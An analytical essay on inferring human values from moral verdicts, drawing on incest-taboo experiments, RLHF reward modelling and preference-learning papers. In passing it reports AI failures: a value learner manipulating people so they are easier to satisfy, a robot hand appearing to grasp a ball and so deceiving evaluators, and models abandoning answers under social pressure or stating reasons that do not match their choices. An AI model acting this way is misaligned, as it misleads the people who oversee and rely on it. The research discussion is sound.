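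But in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations*, Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur point out a flaw in the dog story. In the accidental version, a man eats the dog by mistake because his partner deliberately put its meat in the freezer, so readers may have been condemning the partner. They wrote new stories in pairs. In one pair, a man bakes a birthday cake with flour that contains either weevils or bits of glass, and he either notices and carries on or fails to notice. On a scale from 0 to 6, making the act accidental lowered the average wrongness rating from 4.58 to 1.73 for harmful acts and from 4.14 to 1.81 for disgusting acts.

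Their second study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the design before the researchers collected any data, so its decision could not depend on the results. In it, 401 people in Britain each judged one disgusting act, either an everyday offence like serving contaminated food or a strange private act from earlier research, such as drinking urine. Wrongness ratings fell by a similar amount for both kinds when the act was accidental, from 4.51 to 1.57 for the everyday acts and from 3.90 to 1.24 for the strange ones.

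Sweetman and McManus, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, agree that the older studies exaggerated how much more intent matters for harm than for impurity, but argue that the difference is real. They calculated that the first of Kupfer's studies, with only 14 stories, had about a one in four chance of detecting a small difference. So they wrote 56 more, including one in which a man leaving a subway car either pulls the emergency brake or farts, and gave all 70 to 226 people. On average, people rated intentional acts about 2.1 points worse than accidents, and the gap was half a point wider for harmful acts than for impure ones. Sweetman and McManus also found a difference in the older data when they reanalysed it with a method better suited to rating scales.

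Both teams therefore found that people largely excuse disgusting accidents, though perhaps slightly less readily than harmful ones. This counts against the idea that disgust makes people ignore what the offender knew. It is weaker evidence about incest, because Kupfer and colleagues deliberately left out sexual acts, and Sweetman and McManus based their new stories on Kupfer's. Young and Saxe did use incest, but their stories were not matched in this way. The closest to a clean case is the story Astuti and Bloch told in Madagascar about siblings separated at birth. Listeners excused the siblings but still expected the calamity.

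A person can forgive the siblings without approving of the act. She may say that a couple who did not know they were related did nothing wrong, and still feel that something terrible happened to them. Researchers who ask only how wrong the behaviour was cannot separate her judgment of the couple from her judgment of what happened, and a value learner needs both.

### Which predictions survived

The table marks each prediction by how it fared, although the stories in some rows had little to do with incest.

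| What the experimenter did | Error | Harm-belief | Terminal-value | Tacit-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew attention to possible harm | Failed | Held, but the effect was small | Failed, unless people also care about harm | Held |
| Caused unrelated disgust | Failed | Held | Held | Held |
| Argued for the act and gave time | Mostly failed | Unclear, since people may still have expected harm | Held | Held |
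| Occupied people's minds | Held | Failed, unless people see harm without effort | Held | Held |
| Increased the amount | Held | Mostly failed | Held for absolute rules | Held |
| Made it an accident | Failed, but untested for incest | Held | Held, if the rule is against choosing the act | Failed, but untested for incest |

The tacit-knowledge reading has the best score, but its successes are the weakest evidence. It predicted little or no change in every row, and an experiment can also find no change because its argument was weak or its memory task distracted nobody. Most of the terminal-value reading's successes have the same weakness. The harm-belief reading made predictions that were more likely to fail. It predicted that naming harms would make people harsher and that accidents would make them milder. Both happened, but the effect of naming harms was much too small to account for the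 whole verdict.

The error reading did worst where it depended on disgust from unrelated sources or on people changing their minds when given a good argument. Its defenders can still claim that the aversion is specific to incest and too deep for a paragraph to change. That version is consistent with all six rows, but it no longer makes any prediction that would distinguish the aversion from a value the person holds for its own sake.

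All these results are averages, which can hide differences between people. When Stanley's participants read about the harms, the mean rating for Julie and Mark rose by 0.47. Everyone may have become about half a point harsher, or one person in five may have become more than two points harsher while the rest did not change. In the second case, the harm-belief reading would be right about only one participant in five.

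## Why verdicts alone do not show which reading is right

Group averages cannot show why one particular woman condemns Julie and Mark, and a value learner often has only one person's answers to work from. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no number of answers would settle the question, even for a learner that could already predict everything the person would ever do.

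### Every set of values fits every pattern of behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out a reward function from behaviour. They describe a person by her reward function and a planner, their name for a choice model, which contains all her skill, false beliefs and biases. The learner observes neither of these, only what she does. To make the problem as easy as possible, they give the learner a list of what she would do in every situation.

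The learner now has to split that list into a planner and a reward function. The proof that many splits are possible is short.

1. Choose any reward function, for example one on which incest is the best thing in the world.
2. Define a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour on the list.
3. Together they produce exactly what the person does. The choice in step 1 was arbitrary, so every reward function fits.

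More observation cannot help, because the learner already knew everything she would do. Other ambiguities in reward inference are milder. Doubling every number in a reward function changes none of the person's choices, so that ambiguity is harmless, and a learner can often resolve the others by watching her in more situations. This one can lead to very large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on earlier work to show that, whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest loss possible. They see the result as a case of Hume's point that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

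### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores values looks contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A short instruction to run an explanation's planner on its reward function is enough to reproduce the behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.

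Three absurd explanations come very close to that minimum. In the first, the person values nothing and acts by reflex. In the second, she values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and does it perfectly. In the third, she hates doing exactly what she does and always picks what she hates most. A program needs only a few extra instructions to turn a description of her behaviour into any of these explanations.

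A sensible explanation probably needs more, because it has to state how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers would have to include the size of the effect for each product.

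They present this last step as a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses the right explanation in a single symbol. But simplicity also fails in a way that doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every value in the sensible explanation and give the person a planner that pursues the opposite of what she values, the behaviour is the same and the description is barely longer. Simplicity therefore cannot show whether the member of the Scottish Parliament's committee is against incest or in favour of it.

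Nobody would take that doubt seriously, because people already have beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. They don't think the result is a reason for despair. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions.

People don't share the assumptions that would settle the case of Julie and Mark. A debunker attributes the aversion to incest to a bias in the planner, while a student who calls incest inherently immoral places it in her reward function. Both accounts predict the same verdict, and neither is absurd. The learner also can't settle the matter by asking the student once which of her reactions are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's views of their own values shift with something as trivial as question order,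 and that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

### One verdict from three causes

Suppose that a listener condemns an act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is larger the more she has against the act. For an ordinary act, such as a brother and sister cooking dinner together, x is −3, and she condemns it about 5% of the time. Suppose also that three listeners, Hanna, Dora and Rosa, hear about Julie and Mark. Each finds something that raises x by 4.4, to 1.4, so her chance of condemning the act is 80%.

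Hanna thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the siblings will suffer, and gives that harm a weight of 11. Dora feels disgust at a strength of 4, and each unit raises her judgment by 1.1. Rosa gives the rule against incest a weight of 4.4. The table shows how often each would condemn the siblings if something changed.

| Listener | Source of the 4.4 | As things stand | If believed chance of harm is 0.1 | If disgust falls by half |
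|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | Harm (0.4 × 11) | 80% | 13% | 80% |
| Dora | Disgust (4 × 1.1) | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| Rosa | The rule (4.4) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A learner with a hundred verdicts from each woman on the original story would find no difference between them. Only Hanna's verdict changes when she comes to think harm unlikely, because 0.1 × 11 is only 1.1.

Dora's row fits both the error reading and the tacit-knowledge reading, because they imply the same verdicts and differ on whether her disgust responds to a real danger.

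Most people probably respond to both harm and the rule. A woman who got 2.2 from harm (0.4 × 5.5) and 2.2 from the rule would also start at 80%, and would fall to 44% if she lowered her estimate of the chance of harm to 0.1. Even when a listener cares only about harm, it is hard to tell from her verdict how likely or how bad she thinks the harm is, because a likely, mild harm can add as much as an unlikely, terrible one. A chance of 0.8 with a weight of 5.5 and a chance of 0.2 with a weight of 22 both give 4.4. If both listeners lowered the chance to 0.1, the first would condemn the siblings 8% of the time and the second 31%.

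We can tell Hanna from Rosa in the example only because we assumed the formula. Someone could claim that Hanna values the rule as much as Rosa does but loses sight of it when she hears that the siblings are fine. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that no verdict of Hanna's could refute this. Most of us would find the claim far-fetched, but that judgment is also a normative assumption, though a modest one.

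### Random error stops at 50%

Random error cannot produce the majority against Julie and Mark, so anyone who dismisses that majority as a mistake has to assume a bias. The formula shows how large the bias would have to be. The usual way to represent noise is to multiply x by a number. In Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), this number ranges from zero, where a person chooses at random, to infinity, where she always picks the option she values most.

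For the ordinary act, where x is −3, a setting of 1 gives the original 5%. Lowering the setting to 0.5 gives 18%, and 0.1 gives 43%. At zero the chance is 50%, which is the highest it can go. Reaching 80% requires a positive x, and multiplying x by a positive number cannot change its sign.

A bias can explain the same verdicts, but only if it is large. Adding 4.4 to x multiplies the odds of condemning by about 80. The average effect that Landy and Goodwin found for disgust unrelated to the act being judged, before they corrected for unpublished failures, would add about 0.2. The bias would also have to be specific to incest, and a learner should have evidence for it before subtracting anything so large.

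The 50% limit applies only to questions with two answers. Noise pulls responses towards an even split between the available answers, and the final screen in McHugh's later studies offered three, two of which condemned the act. Someone clicking at random would condemn Julie and Mark two times in three, which is still short of 80%. They would also say they had no reason one time in three. If one participant in ten clicked at random, random clicking would account for about 3 of the 17 to 19 in every hundred who said they had no reason.

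### How developers turn choices into rewards

Language models acquire values, or something that works like values, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers from a model. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters will choose, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the same S-shaped formula as in the example, applied to the difference between two scores. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model:

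chance of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose one answer condemns Julie and Mark, the other says they did nothing wrong, and raters prefer the condemning answer 80% of the time. The reward model will then score the condemning answer about 1.4 higher, whether the raters are all like Hanna, all like Dora or all like Rosa. The gap will be the same if four raters in five always condemn the siblings and the fifth never does, because the formula treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's inconsistency.

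A reward model gives more reward to answers favored by a consistent bias than to answers favored by a wavering conviction. If every rater preferred the condemning answer every time, the best-fitting reward gap between it and the alternative would be infinite, and developers could keep the gap finite only by limiting how closely the model fits the data.

The usual version of this method also assumes that raters judge only what happened in the behaviour they see. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road well away from it. A rater who sees a car drive safely along the cliff may prefer the short road. But a car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it cannot copy the drive perfectly.

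The same assumption would lead a reward model to misread a listener who agrees with Jacobson that the siblings were reckless. If the model treats her verdict as a judgment of the outcome, it will infer that she dislikes a result in which nobody suffered.

Some researchers have replaced the assumption with one on which raters judge each step by how good a choice it was, assuming the agent acts perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters go by what they *believe* the agent can do. When they primed human raters to think differently about an agent's abilities, the raters' preferences changed significantly. In simulations, training usually worked best when raters' beliefs were close to an ideal based on what the agent could really achieve, though nobody could compute that ideal in practice. The experiment with human raters shows that preferences contain beliefs that the usual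 method records as values.

### Inferring beliefs and errors along with values

Evans and colleagues were among the first to have a program infer a person's values, false beliefs and biases together. In one of their invented cases, a diner sets off for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. A learner that allows only for noise would infer that he prefers doughnuts or chooses rather randomly. Their program can also represent a diner who overvalues whatever is close, and so prefers the café from a distance but gives in at the shop door. It can represent false beliefs too, as when a diner walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed.

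The program starts with many combinations of values, beliefs and biases, and adjusts the probability of each according to how well it predicts the diner's route. In one test the diner chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program put the probability that he preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same three walks also judged that he preferred it. A program that did not allow for the bias inferred that he preferred doughnuts.

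The same method could represent Hanna, Dora and Rosa, and on the verdicts alone it would correctly divide its probability among them. But it can detect only the errors its designers thought to include. Evans and colleagues also judged the program by whether its conclusions matched those of ordinary people, and they say the field needs a better standard. Agreement is a reasonable test for doughnuts, because most people recognise temptation, but it would not work for incest, because people disagree about whether the aversion is an error.

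*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) focuses on false beliefs. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, and they crashed often. Reddy and colleagues searched for the physics under which the players' moves would have made sense, and found a slower game than the real one. A learner that assumed the players were skilled might have concluded that they liked crashing. The researchers' system then worked out where each player was trying to go and chose moves that would get the craft there in the real game. With this help, players landed much more often and crashed less.

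The method worked because the researchers knew the players' goals in some tasks. They estimated the players' beliefs from those tasks, then used those beliefs to interpret other behaviour. One such task was not enough, since any moves make sense if the player believes that everything leads to the target. In a simulation, a rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this one, a result that Reddy and colleagues connect to Armstrong and Mindermann's. For moral verdicts, the equivalent would be to estimate what a woman expects to happen to siblings by looking at choices in which her values are not in doubt, such as a bet on whether a real pair will still be speaking in five years.

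Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, worked out when knowing what people believe about an AI's behavior is enough to recover their values. They start with a case where people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, but evaluators watching a video thought it had grasped the ball and approved. A learner that knew what the evaluators believed could attribute their approval to grasping, which they did want.

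In Lang and Forré's theory, a person's feedback is a sum over features of the situation, where each term is the amount of a feature she believes is present multiplied by how much she cares about it. Hanna's 0.4 × 11 is such a sum with one term. They prove that the learner can recover everything the person values if her beliefs vary enough, across the things she sees, to cover every possible combination of features.

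Suppose the only features are harm and a broken rule, and a listener expects harm with a chance of 0.4 in every story about siblings. All the learner can establish is that

0.4 × (weight on harm) + (weight on the rule) = 4.4

Weights of 11 on harm and 0 on the rule satisfy this, as do 0 and 4.4 and infinitely many other pairs. One more story, in which she puts the chance of harm at 0.1, is enough to determine the weights. If the total falls to 1.1, she cares only about harm; if it stays at 4.4, she cares only about the rule; and if it falls to 2.75, the weights are 5.5 and 2.2.

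The theorem requires the learner to know what she believes, and it usually does not. Lang and Forré relax this condition and suggest using large AI models to estimate what people believe, but they have not tried this on people.

Their method could find that Dora gives disgust a weight of 1.1, but not whether avoiding disgust is something she values or a bias she would be glad to lose, because the formula treats every weight as a value. Varying a person's beliefs can therefore separate Hanna from the other two, but not Dora from Rosa. To separate those two, a learner has to assume something about what makes a reaction a value, for instance that a person's values are the reactions she stands by.

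### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose a learner wrongly concludes that Hanna judges as Rosa does, and advises Hanna on a case where she would put the chance of harm at 0.1. It will expect her to condemn the act 80% of the time, but she would do so 13% of the time. If it instead dismisses Rosa's verdict as disgust, it will treat an act as acceptable when she condemns it on principle.

The problem can get worse when the learner also influences the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes, when they buy the product, that they really like it. They show that a learner trying to satisfy someone's values may do better by its own measure if it makes her easier to satisfy. The learner needs only to give some small probability to the idea that her new behaviour reflects what she wanted all along. A chatbot that argued with people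 as Haidt's interviewer did, and then recorded their final verdicts, would be learning values that it had helped to produce.

### Language models and the harmless-taboo stories

A value learner today would probably contain a language model, and researchers have given Haidt's stories to several language models. In *The moral reasoning of LLMs*, Bonnay and Enguehard (2024) asked GPT-4, by now an old model, to rate seven acts from 0 to 100 and justify each rating. It gave 95 to a man's act of having sex with a chicken before cooking and eating it. Its reasons included the risk of food poisoning, although he cooks the chicken. When the researchers replied that the act was gross but harmed nobody, GPT-4 accepted that there was no clear victim and lowered its rating to 89.

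Many of Haidt's participants did something similar, except that GPT-4 did not seem to run out of reasons. Its ratings for the seven acts also correlated strongly with the share of people who thought someone should stop each act.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports tests of three later OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. They condemned the acts slightly less than people do. Their ratings of how wrong an act was depended on their ratings of how much it would bother them, not on their ratings of how harmful it was. Haidt, Koller and Dias had found a similar pattern among people in Brazil and Philadelphia, and Greene took their result as a sign that feelings produced the verdicts. But these models learned the pattern from text, without a body that could feel sick. The same pattern of ratings can therefore have different causes, in people as well as in machines.

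The researchers then tested GPT-5's actions as well as its judgments. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped users who asked for help carrying them out. In a control case, in which the user openly meant harm, it always refused. The researchers regard its willingness to help with acts it condemned as a failure to turn moral judgment into action. It may also be a defensible policy, since a shopkeeper can find a customer's plans for a chicken disgusting and still sell it to him. A learner that inferred GPT-5's values from its verdicts would reach a different conclusion about whether it objects to harmless taboo acts than one that inferred them from its actions.

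Experiments on models are a poor substitute for experiments on people here. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models matched human ratings on 30 moral scenarios that were probably close to their training data, but their ratings failed to reflect changes of a few words. People rated campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones, while the models mostly rated the two the same. Julie and Mark are among the most widely discussed characters in moral psychology, so a model's verdict on them may largely repeat what people have written.

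Models may also have biases that people lack. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), negative but irrelevant text made most of the models tested more likely to call an action wrong, whereas unrelated disgust hardly affects people. In *MM-MoralBench* (2024), a picture-based test, people rated violations of sanctity as the most wrong, but most models performed worst on these and often labelled them as matters of care or fairness. A learner with that tendency would mistake Rosa's rule for Hanna's worry about harm.

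### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the workings of a mind might reveal what its behaviour cannot. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. She would call in either case, but if she were a computer program, her code would show which explanation was right. Even then, someone reading the code would have to be sure that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represented that chance.

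Researchers can examine language models in this way, though only roughly. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it read stories about one kind of offence, such as violations of sanctity. Subtracting its average activity on other stories gave a direction for that moral concern. These directions also picked out the relevant posts in a hand-labelled collection from Reddit. Pushing a model's activity along one of the directions shifted its moral answers predictably.

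The directions for care and sanctity were clearly distinct, and Yu and colleagues count this as evidence for moral foundations theory and against Schein and Gray's view that all condemnation is about harm. The evidence is weak because people use different words for incest and for assault, so a model that learned from their writing would probably separate the two even if every writer had a victim in mind. The method is more promising for finding out whether a particular model's verdict depends on its representation of harm, since an experimenter can change that representation directly and see what happens, which is not yet possible with people.

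### Reasons that do not match choices

Asking a model why it condemned something is easier, but several studies in 2026 found mismatches between models' reasons and their choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma and one about a broken promise. They sorted the answers by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20% for adults.

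Most models' reasons broadly agreed with their choices. The association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, cited lofty principles while making choices that the researchers considered typical of a lower stage.

This mismatch is hard to interpret. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person at any stage may decide that Heinz should or should not steal the drug. Other language models did the scoring, and none of the six dilemmas involved a harmless taboo. The study is better evidence that models discuss every problem in much the same elevated way than that their reasons are false.

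In a Harvard study described in an Ash Center media release, Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu gave Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models a series of difficult trade-offs. According to Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), these included taboo trade-offs, which involve a sacred value. The models wrote that they felt conflicted, then made sweeping and decisive choices. A learner can reasonably infer that a person who says she is torn gives real weight to both sides, but it could not safely infer the same about these models.

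Models can also change their verdicts without being given a reason. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then told them that experts or most people favoured one answer, without saying why. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right answer, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when pushed towards the wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were 37%.

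Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models could not tell good moral pressure from bad. But before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only about half the time, which is roughly chance. If their first answers were unrelated to the benchmark, we have little reason to expect changes to those answers to follow it.

Under the strongest pressure, GPT-4o-mini changed 68% of the moral answers that had matched the benchmark, and GPT-4o changed 13%. If developers use models in place of human raters, some of the verdicts they collect will probably depend on who seemed to agree.

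## Which questions a learner should ask, and how to act before they are answered

Royzman and colleagues begin their paper with a story about a can of tuna. Bernie offers it to his officemate Cassie, who declines because she eats only dolphin-free tuna and the can has no label. He explains that it contains skipjack, which dolphins don't associate with, and she still declines. Her refusal may still be reasonable, because she may doubt Bernie's research or have a rule against accepting presents from officemates that she would rather not mention. Bernie can find out only by asking about these possibilities. A value learner has the same task with a woman who condemns Julie and Mark and has run out of reasons.

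### A question for each reading

| Reading | What the learner needs to find out | Result that counts against the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-belief | Does she still condemn the act when she really believes that nobody gets hurt? | She does |
| Error | Does she still condemn it when her disgust has faded, and would she choose to keep the reaction? | She does, and she would |
| Tacit-knowledge | Does the rule still protect anyone? | It does not |
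| Terminal-value | What would she give up to uphold the rule? | Almost nothing |

The learner can pick a case where she already expects little harm, since it can't make her believe that nobody gets hurt. A brother and sister in their eighties who have outlived the rest of their family give her much less to worry about than two students do. If she condemns them just as firmly, harm was probably not her reason.

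To test whether disgust is behind her verdict, the learner could ask her again after she has heard the story many times, or describe the act in the flat language of a legal summary. If she still condemns the act, that is evidence only against the version of the error reading in which she condemns it because she feels sick. An aversion might lead her to condemn the act without feeling sick, so the learner also has to ask whether she would keep her reaction if she could choose.

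She cannot tell the learner whether the rule still protects anyone, because that depends on what happens in families that break it. If good evidence shows that these families come to no harm, the tacit-knowledge reading fails however she responds. Her response can still help explain her objection. If she drops it, she cared about the protection. If she wants to keep objecting, she values the rule itself. If she wishes she could stop but can't, the reaction is an error by her own standards.

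A terminal value need not be absolute, so a person's willingness to give up a rule is evidence against her valuing it terminally only if she would give it up for very little. For example, someone who would drop her objection to save a parliamentary committee an afternoon's work hardly values the rule.

### Updating on the answers

The earlier example of Hanna, Dora and Rosa shows how useful the answers are. Each woman condemns Julie and Mark 80% of the time, Hanna because she expects harm, Dora because she is disgusted and Rosa because she values the rule. Suppose a learner is talking to one of them, doesn't know which, and gives each a probability of one third.

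The learner first asks about a case where the woman puts the chance of harm at 0.1 instead of 0.4, and she still condemns the act. Hanna would do so 13% of the time and the other two 80% of the time. The learner multiplies each of the three starting probabilities, 33%, by the matching chance of this answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For Hanna, 33 × 0.13 is about 4.3, and for each of the others 33 × 0.80 is about 26, so Hanna's share falls to about 8%.

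The learner then asks her after her disgust has also fallen by half, and she condemns the act again. Dora would now condemn it only 31% of the time.

| What the learner has seen | Hanna (harm) | Dora (disgust) | Rosa (the rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original verdict | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| She still condemns when she thinks harm unlikely | 8% | 46% | 46% |
| She still condemns when her disgust has also halved | 2% | 27% | 71% |

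If the woman's disgust had disappeared, the learner would have raised the probability that she was Rosa to 92%, which is a reason to make the test as strong as possible. If she had stopped condemning the act at the first step, the learner would have put the probability that she was Hanna at 69%. The 27% probability that she is Dora covers both the error and tacit-knowledge readings, and only evidence about families or about what she wants can separate them.

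These figures depend on two assumptions. The learner assumes that earlier answers don't influence later ones, but a woman who remembers her last answer may repeat it to seem consistent. The learner also assumes that her belief about harm really changed. Suppose she may have only appeared to accept that harm was unlikely, and the chance that her belief really changed was one half. Hanna would then condemn the act about 47% of the time, and Hanna's share would fall only to 23%. If the chance was one in ten, Hanna's share would be 31%, and the learner would have learned almost nothing from the question.

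### Asking without arguing

Arguing with Hanna is an obvious way to change her belief, but it is also where a learner is most likely to go wrong. In Royzman's interviews, people who heard that no harm had occurred stopped giving harm as a reason but still expected it. A learner that treated the withdrawn reason as an abandoned belief would put Hanna's estimate of the chance of harm at 0.1 when it was still 0.4. When she went on condemning the siblings, the learner would conclude that she valued the rule for its own sake.

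The learner should therefore ask what a person believes about the case separately from whether she thinks the act was wrong, and without suggesting an answer. It can ask "How do you expect the two of them to get on in five years' time?" rather than "No harm was done, so why was it wrong?", which invites her to drop the subject of harm. Asking whether the act was "OK" is also risky, because some people take the word to mean what society accepts. The learner can ask what she thinks and then, separately, what most people would think. It should also let her say that she has a reason but can't put it well.

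The order and timing of the questions matter too. When Royzman and colleagues measured how believable the story was, they put the question about real-world effects last, because they expected very negative answers that might influence the others. In their longest study they spread the questions over several weeks, and also measured how much each student liked to seem consistent and make a good impression. Neither trait was significantly related to doubts about the siblings' relationship, so the students probably had not adjusted their beliefs to match their verdicts.

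Asking a person the same question twice shows whether they have a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that a real preference should last over time, survive rewording, predict the person's behavior and fit their related attitudes. They examined two collections of ratings that researchers use to study what people want from chatbots. In one, about 20% of the pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In the other, someone gave the top harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version.

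People who rated more consistently also rated requests as about 13 points more harmful on average. For 18.6% of requests, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority view of whether the request was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes ratings more lenient. But a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so removing inconsistent raters may partly select for severe ones. The researchers say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a trained model.

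Asking the same question again next month would not distinguish Dora from Rosa either, since both would give the same answer. Repeating the question is most useful for finding people who had no opinion about Julie and Mark until a researcher asked them.

### When people condemn for different reasons

Developers usually train a reward model on the choices of many raters without recording who made which choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Hanna's belief about harm, Dora's disgust and the rater's identity are all hidden context.

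One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The few poorer users need the information badly. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so the model learns to leave the grant out.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that the standard method of learning from raters' comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, the average chance that a rater prefers an answer to each of the alternatives. It also proves that no method that sees only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. If four raters in five mildly dislike an answer and the fifth cares about it deeply, the mild dislike will probably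 decide the ranking.

Their own method gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, and developers can treat a wide range as a sign of hidden context. They tested it on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful, but which didn't record which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of their method, using the bottom of each range as the score, did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

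When a learner judges an action by the lowest value in the range of moral verdicts, it gives something close to a veto to whoever objects most strongly, whether out of principle or disgust. Detecting disagreement is more useful here than this rule for acting on it, because it shows the learner where to ask more questions.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out which questions would help. We can apply their results to Julie and Mark by supposing that 80% of raters condemn them and 20% don't, when the raters have to choose one or the other. At least three different populations would produce this result:

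- Everyone is unsure and condemns the siblings 80% of the time.
- Four people in five always condemn them and the fifth never does.
- Three in five always condemn them, and the other two have no view and toss a coin.

Two raters picked at random will disagree 32% of the time in all three populations. But a rater who is asked the same question twice will contradict herself 32% of the time in the first population, never in the second and 20% of the time in the third. The gap between each of these rates and 32% shows how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters. Letting people answer "neither" shows directly how many have no view.

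Saravanan and colleagues suggest that a learner should average out noise, give people different answers where they persistently disagree, and ask more questions or hold back where many have no view. They proved that a learner can't reliably choose among these responses if its only data are anonymous forced choices. They have so far tested their method only on simulated data, and they assume that a person's second answer to a question doesn't depend on her memory of the first.

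*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) contains a related proof that a broad class of statistical methods cannot reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary without information about who gave each answer. *MiCRo* (2025) tries to recover the groups people belong to by treating the data as a mixture of hidden subpopulations, whose number the designers have to choose. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) aims to infer a new person's reward function from a few of her choices, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends choosing questions strategically to identify each person's preferences quickly.

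Selecting which questions to ask seems to work better with one person than with many. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that on labels from many human raters, none of the methods tested learned more from selected questions than from random ones. The researchers think the raters' preferences were probably too mixed for methods that assume a single set of values.

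Grouping people by their choices is not enough to find their reasons, because Hanna, Dora and Rosa would all be in the group that condemns incest. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that raters may disagree because a question is ambiguous or they interpret it differently. In the case of Julie and Mark, some raters may be judging the two siblings and others incest in general.

### Acting before the answers are in

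Often the learner has no time to ask every question. Suppose the member of the Scottish Parliament's committee has to vote next week on whether to legalise incest between consenting adults, and the learner has reached the last row of the table, where it puts the probability that she values the rule at 71%.

If the learner advises her to vote for legalisation and she does value the rule, she will have voted against her own values. If it advises her to keep the ban and her verdict was a mistake, she will have helped to prosecute couples for no reason she would endorse, despite caring about personal freedom. When the two errors are equally bad by her own standards, the learner should follow her verdict. It should override the verdict only if enforcing a mistake would be more than about 2.4 times (71/29) as bad as voting against her values.

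This treats all of the remaining 29% as a mistake. Some of it belongs to the tacit-knowledge reading, which also supports the ban, so the real threshold is higher. The consequences of a mistake also differ between decisions. The same probabilities might justify leaving novels that include incest out of the learner's recommendations to her, but not helping her draft a longer prison sentence for it.

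A further question is worth asking if the answer could change the learner's decision and asking loses fewer points than the mistakes it would prevent. If either mistake loses 10 points, following her verdict has an expected loss of 2.9 points, so an answer that would settle the matter is worth up to 2.9 points. A question that could only move the 71% to 60% or 80% is not worth asking, because the learner would follow her verdict in either case.

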